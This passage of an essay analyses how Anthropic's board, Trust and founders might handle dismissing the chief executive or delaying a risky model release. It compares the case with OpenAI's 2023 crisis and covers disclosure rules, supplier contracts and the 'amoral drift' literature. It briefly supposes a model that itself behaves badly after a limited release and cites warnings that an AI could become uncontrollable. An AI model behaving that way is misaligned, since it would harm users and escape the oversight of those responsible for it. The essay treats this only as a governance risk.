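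OpenAI's directors did none of this before they voted. Anthropic's directors would find it hard to do in secret, because a formal committee of inquiry needs a board vote, and the chief executive and his sister, who chairs the board, would both be at the meeting. The directors could start informally, but would have to assume he would hear about it within days.

They also couldn't safely sound out the large shareholders. Federal rules generally bar a listed company from giving some investors market-moving news before others, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. Amazon and Google might therefore get little more warning than the one minute Microsoft had in 2023.

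The board then votes four to three, or four to two if the chief executive, Dario Amodei, abstains because of his conflict of interest. He loses his job but remains a director, because the other directors can't remove him from the board. Shareholders elect him to that seat, and the founders' share carries most of the vote. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and removed him as a director at the same meeting. Amodei would keep his vote and hear most of what the directors planned next, unless they set up a committee without him.

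A listed company has four business days to report a chief executive's departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board acted on a Friday, as OpenAI's did, the report would be due the following Thursday. OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back by the Tuesday night. In practice, Anthropic would have to announce the news almost at once, because Nasdaq requires companies to promptly publish information likely to move their share price.

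The regulator's form requires the fact and date of the departure but not a reason, so OpenAI's one sentence about candour would have been enough. But a misleading explanation would be punishable by law, so Anthropic's lawyers would cut the statement down to what the directors could prove. If the directors had only a strong suspicion, they would end up publishing much the same sentence as OpenAI's, but after a finished inquiry they could still give specifics, such as which tests were incomplete and when the chief executive knew.

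The directors would also need someone to run the company immediately. Hastings or Chris Liddell could do it for a few months, and neither is likely to try to bring the old chief executive back, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI. But neither could settle an argument between research teams, and staff might see either of them as the man who had just voted their boss out. A co-founder would be a much better successor, partly because of who controls the founders' share.

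### What the other founders would do

A majority of the seven co-founders directs that share, so the dismissed chief executive and his sister, both co-founders, would need only two others to side with them.

A dismissed chief executive might lose his place in the Founder LLC. According to Ya Libnan, founders can lose their membership if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". The list does not include dismissal without cause. Boards often prefer not to allege cause, because dismissal is then quicker and avoids a fight over what the word means. Anthropic's directors would have a reason to allege it, because a dismissal without cause would leave him with one of seven votes over the largest block in the company. If the allegation held up, the LLC would have six members, and a majority would still take four votes. If the six split evenly, the founders' share would follow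 the Class A vote.

The founders could also leave together, as they did when they quit OpenAI in 2020, and they have stayed united since. A charter can't stop them from resigning, but a founder who quits can lose their place in the LLC, and if five of the seven left, the share itself would disappear after 90 days. They would give up majority control of the general vote in a company worth about $1.5 trillion. Altman and Greg Brockman had nothing comparable to lose by going to Microsoft, since the board had already taken away their seats.

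This makes a joint departure a worse option for the founders, but the threat of one may still be nearly as effective. The directors would have to decide whether seven people who had already left one AI company over a disagreement would do so again. With a $1.5 trillion company at stake, I would not assume that they would stay.

The staff could follow them, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to follow Altman. One new deterrent is that employees lose their special voting stock, Class E, if they join a competitor, according to Rijo. An employee could therefore threaten to leave and still vote to override the Trust, but couldn't vote after joining a rival. The stock has no financial value, so losing it would hardly worry someone whose new employer was offering millions of dollars. But a walkout to a rival would remove the Trust's angriest opponents from the vote, and the employees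 who stayed would probably be more sympathetic to the trustees.

Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, Anthropic's would have a public share price to watch when the stock market opened on Monday morning. A 10% fall from the offer price would cost shareholders about $150 billion, including about $2 billion for each founder. The price might not fall that far, and some investors might welcome a more conventional manager. Class A shareholders couldn't use their votes to undo the dismissal. But much of the staff's wealth is likely to depend on the share price, and the terms on which Anthropic next raises money also depend on it, so a fall would put indirect pressure on the directors.

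### Who could bring the chief executive back

| Route | Who would have to agree | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The board reverses itself | One of the four directors, plus the three who opposed the dismissal | Hours |
| The trustees replace a director | Probably three of the four present trustees, plus a replacement willing to reinstate him | Days, or longer for the designated director |
| Founders and employees override the Trust | The founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | At least three weeks, probably more |
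| The Delaware Court of Chancery declares the dismissal invalid | A judge, who would examine the procedure | Weeks |

The first route is a majority vote of the board, which is how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. A four-to-three majority would be lost if one director changed their mind, so everyone who wanted the chief executive back would pressure the four who voted for dismissal, especially whoever seemed most worn down.

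Anthropic's founders could appeal to trustees who had not taken part in the decision, and the trustees could reverse it by replacing just one director. OpenAI had no equivalent route. The trustees could instead announce that they stood by the board, which would make the directors' position much stronger, because anyone trying to pressure them into backing down would know that their seats were safe. It would therefore be reckless for the directors to vote before consulting the trustees.

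The override is slow because it requires a shareholder vote. Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, and for a vote like this, federal rules normally require a company to file a draft of the voting papers at least ten days before sending them out. Even if the charter allowed the founders to act in writing without a meeting, federal rules would generally require a 20-day wait. The trust agreement may add further steps.

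That is a long time to run a company under a disputed chief executive, so the formal vote would probably never take place. The two sides would spend the first week estimating who would win it and then settle. The directors might well win if they had a finished inquiry, the trustees' public support and a co-founder willing to take over. Without a successor the staff respected, they would probably give in within days, and the override would have mattered only as a threat.

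### Case two: the directors block a release

In the second case, nobody doubts the chief executive's honesty. A new model is ready and would bring in $2 billion a month. It is unclear from the tests whether the model could help an amateur attack a power grid. The founders want to release it with extra monitoring, and investors expect the release. The four Trust-elected directors want three more months of tests.

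The directors would know less than in the first case. A layperson can follow a dispute about what a chief executive told the board, but this evidence is technical, and people who report to management would have written most of it. Outside experts would help. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to let outside evaluators work within the company, and the directors could question them without going through the chief executive.

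The directors might first have to establish that the decision is theirs because, as Stokel-Walker noted, the prospectus leaves it unclear who has the final say. Four directors could pass a resolution requiring board approval to release this model, which the managers would then have to obey. If the chief executive released the model without that approval, the second case would become the first.

No federal form specifically asks a company to report a postponed model. Nasdaq's rule on prompt disclosure covers important product news, but it usually lets a company keep a matter confidential while secrecy serves a legitimate purpose and nobody leaks it. If Anthropic had already given investors a release date, it could not safely leave that date uncorrected. Otherwise the public might hear nothing until the next quarterly report or until a competitor's employee posted about the delay. Shareholders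 who sued over the delay would have a weak case, because the draft prospectus warned that Anthropic's decisions "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of its shares.

The founders would all still have their jobs. The dispute would be less heated as a result, because the staff would have no dismissed leader to rally behind, and some safety researchers would agree with the directors. But the founders would still run the company after losing the dispute. They would manage the people who carried out the extra tests, and they could ask the board at every meeting to reconsider the release.

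Dismissing a chief executive does the most damage in the first few days, and the damage eases if the new one copes. A blocked release, by contrast, costs $2 billion in the first month and $6 billion by the end of the third, so the directors have to keep deciding to hold firm as the losses grow. The override is useless against a two-week delay, because the model would be released before the votes could be counted. A three-month delay gives the founders time to use it, but they would have to persuade employees to end the Trust over a model that some of their colleagues considered unsafe, which is harder than asking them to rescue a popular boss.

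A compromise seems the most likely result. Anthropic has already restricted one model, Mythos Preview, to a limited group of users because it was unusually good at cybersecurity, and it chose not to build image and video generators to save its computing power for research and safety. The founders will evidently give up some revenue for caution when the idea is theirs. They might offer the directors a release to a few hundred vetted customers. That would work well if the danger came from amateurs misusing the model, but if the directors feared that the model itself would behave badly, a few hundred customers could be enough for it to do damage.

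In this second case, the Trust's directors could get much of what they wanted without defeating anyone, but they would need four votes and would have to hear about the release before it happened.

### Suppliers and their contracts

In 2023 OpenAI depended on one big supplier, Microsoft. Anthropic has several and owes them far more. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $67 billion a year. The company has ordered computers for a much larger business than it has now, and it must pay for them even if the board blocks the release of its next model.

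Anthropic has enough money to get through a dispute in the next year or so. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the share sales added about $117 billion. Together they cover the year's commitments about three and a half times. A three-month delay that cost $6 billion would be painful but would not endanger the company. The long-term commitments are a greater risk, because Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing very fast. If a board delayed every major model by three months, Anthropic would eventually have trouble meeting them.

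The contracts also give suppliers some particular levers:

- Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (in effect, IOUs) in place of rent for chips. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% interest normally and 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the difference is $400 million a year.
- Google could still provide about $10 billion in further funding, subject to conditions that include revenue targets.
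- AMD has agreed to buy up to $2.5 billion more of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic receives and installs its chips.

A delayed model could put Google's money at risk. Outsiders can see only redacted versions of the agreements, but dismissing a chief executive doesn't obviously trigger any of their terms.

Anthropic has several suppliers, so each is less dangerous to it than Microsoft was to OpenAI. If one were slow to deliver, Anthropic could rely on the others for a while, though moving a large model between different kinds of chip takes work. Every supplier also wants a customer with $900 billion of orders to stay in business.

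But Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI too, and Satya Nadella still offered OpenAI's staff jobs, though he never had to hire them. Google and Microsoft both build their own AI models and could make Anthropic's researchers the same offer within hours. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $200 billion at the offer price, and Google might see reinstating the chief executive as the quickest way to protect it.

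### Amoral drift

Some legal scholars think pressures like these will defeat any such structure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes its title from an idea by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how companies lose their principles.

The argument begins with a company that could make more money by polluting a river. A bidder who plans to do so offers shareholders more than the market price. Someone with 100 shares out of a billion may hate the plan, but her decision won't affect the result, so she doesn't feel responsible and takes the money. Enough others do the same, and the bidder wins. Directors who see this coming pollute the river themselves, to keep the share price high and protect their seats. This can happen without a bid, because many directors believe the law requires them to maximise profit.

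Hart and Zingales's remedies all take power from ordinary shareholders. They include shares with unequal votes and a board like a charity's, and Anthropic now has versions of both. A bidder who bought every Class A share would get 49.9% of the general vote and no say in who fills the Trust's four seats.

The chapter argues that such remedies don't guard against the people who pose the greater danger in AI companies. It calls them "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who stand to gain enormously from future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their shareholders, then gave large financial stakes to the people they most needed. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its superstakeholders brought him back.

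Anthropic's listing, which came after the chapter appeared, has strengthened the chapter's argument. Investors have lost the power to override the Trust, and employees have apparently gained a part in it. Seven technology companies, five of which already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering. They have no vote, but on the chapter's argument they could influence a dismissal without one.

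OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 because they didn't trust him, not to slow the company down. The revolt that followed shows that staff and suppliers can overpower a board, but it is weaker evidence that they did so for profit, since some employees acted out of fear or concern for safety when they signed the letter calling for his return. At Anthropic, the founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, which should also make them care less about the share price, though not necessarily less about beating competitors.

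The chapter also reviews research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. These companies seem to keep to their missions better when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the managers. They also do well when the directors think of themselves almost as owners. Anthropic's trustees have that separation, but the chapter doubts that people on one-year terms will develop a sense of ownership, and the trustees' high turnover since it was published supports that doubt. In either of the two cases, a sense of ownership might decide whether a trustee spent two difficult weeks defending the board or let their term run out.

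Drift can also happen through negotiation. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement. Tax law scholar Ellen Aprill said of OpenAI Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker).

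Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. Only weeks after the turmoil at OpenAI ended, he drew five lessons and "one dire warning" from it in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023). A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, says he showed how poorly suited traditional corporate governance is to AI. He warned about catastrophe, concluding that it would be too late for a board to act once an AI became uncontrollable, according to *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023). He thought good governance could help "in the transitional phase" (quoted in Board Agenda), but that governments would have to take over.

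Tallarita returned to the subject after Anthropic filed its listing documents. In the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), he and Frazier discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The second case is a small version of that problem. Four directors can fairly easily hold a model back for a few weeks, but they have no power over the company's rivals, who may release something similar in the meantime. A government could make every company wait.

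### What the rules still change

Charters matter even when the board doesn't have the staff or the computers on its side, because formal rules determine whose consent is needed. OpenAI's directors had to take Altman back, but he returned without his board seat, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on. The employees had to accept less than they had demanded because only the old board could legally appoint the new one.

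Anthropic's directors would have more bargaining power than OpenAI's did. The chief executive's allies couldn't remove them at an ordinary shareholder meeting, and the founders would lose their majority of the general vote if they carried out a threat to leave together. Those rules might give the directors a few weeks, compared with the four days OpenAI's had. A few weeks is long enough to publish evidence, let a new chief executive meet the staff and find out how many of the people who threatened to resign have done so.

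The extra time would help little if the directors had no explanation to give and nobody to put in charge. Anthropic's rules don't require them to prepare an explanation or a successor. The most useful preparation would be to find a co-founder who could run the company and would accept the job in a crisis. If that person and three other founders sided with the directors, supporters of the dismissal would hold the 50.1% vote, and on Mowshowitz's reading the employees couldn't override the Trust without them. The directors might find it uncomfortable to raise this with a co-founder, but the best time to do so is before anyone has done anything wrong.
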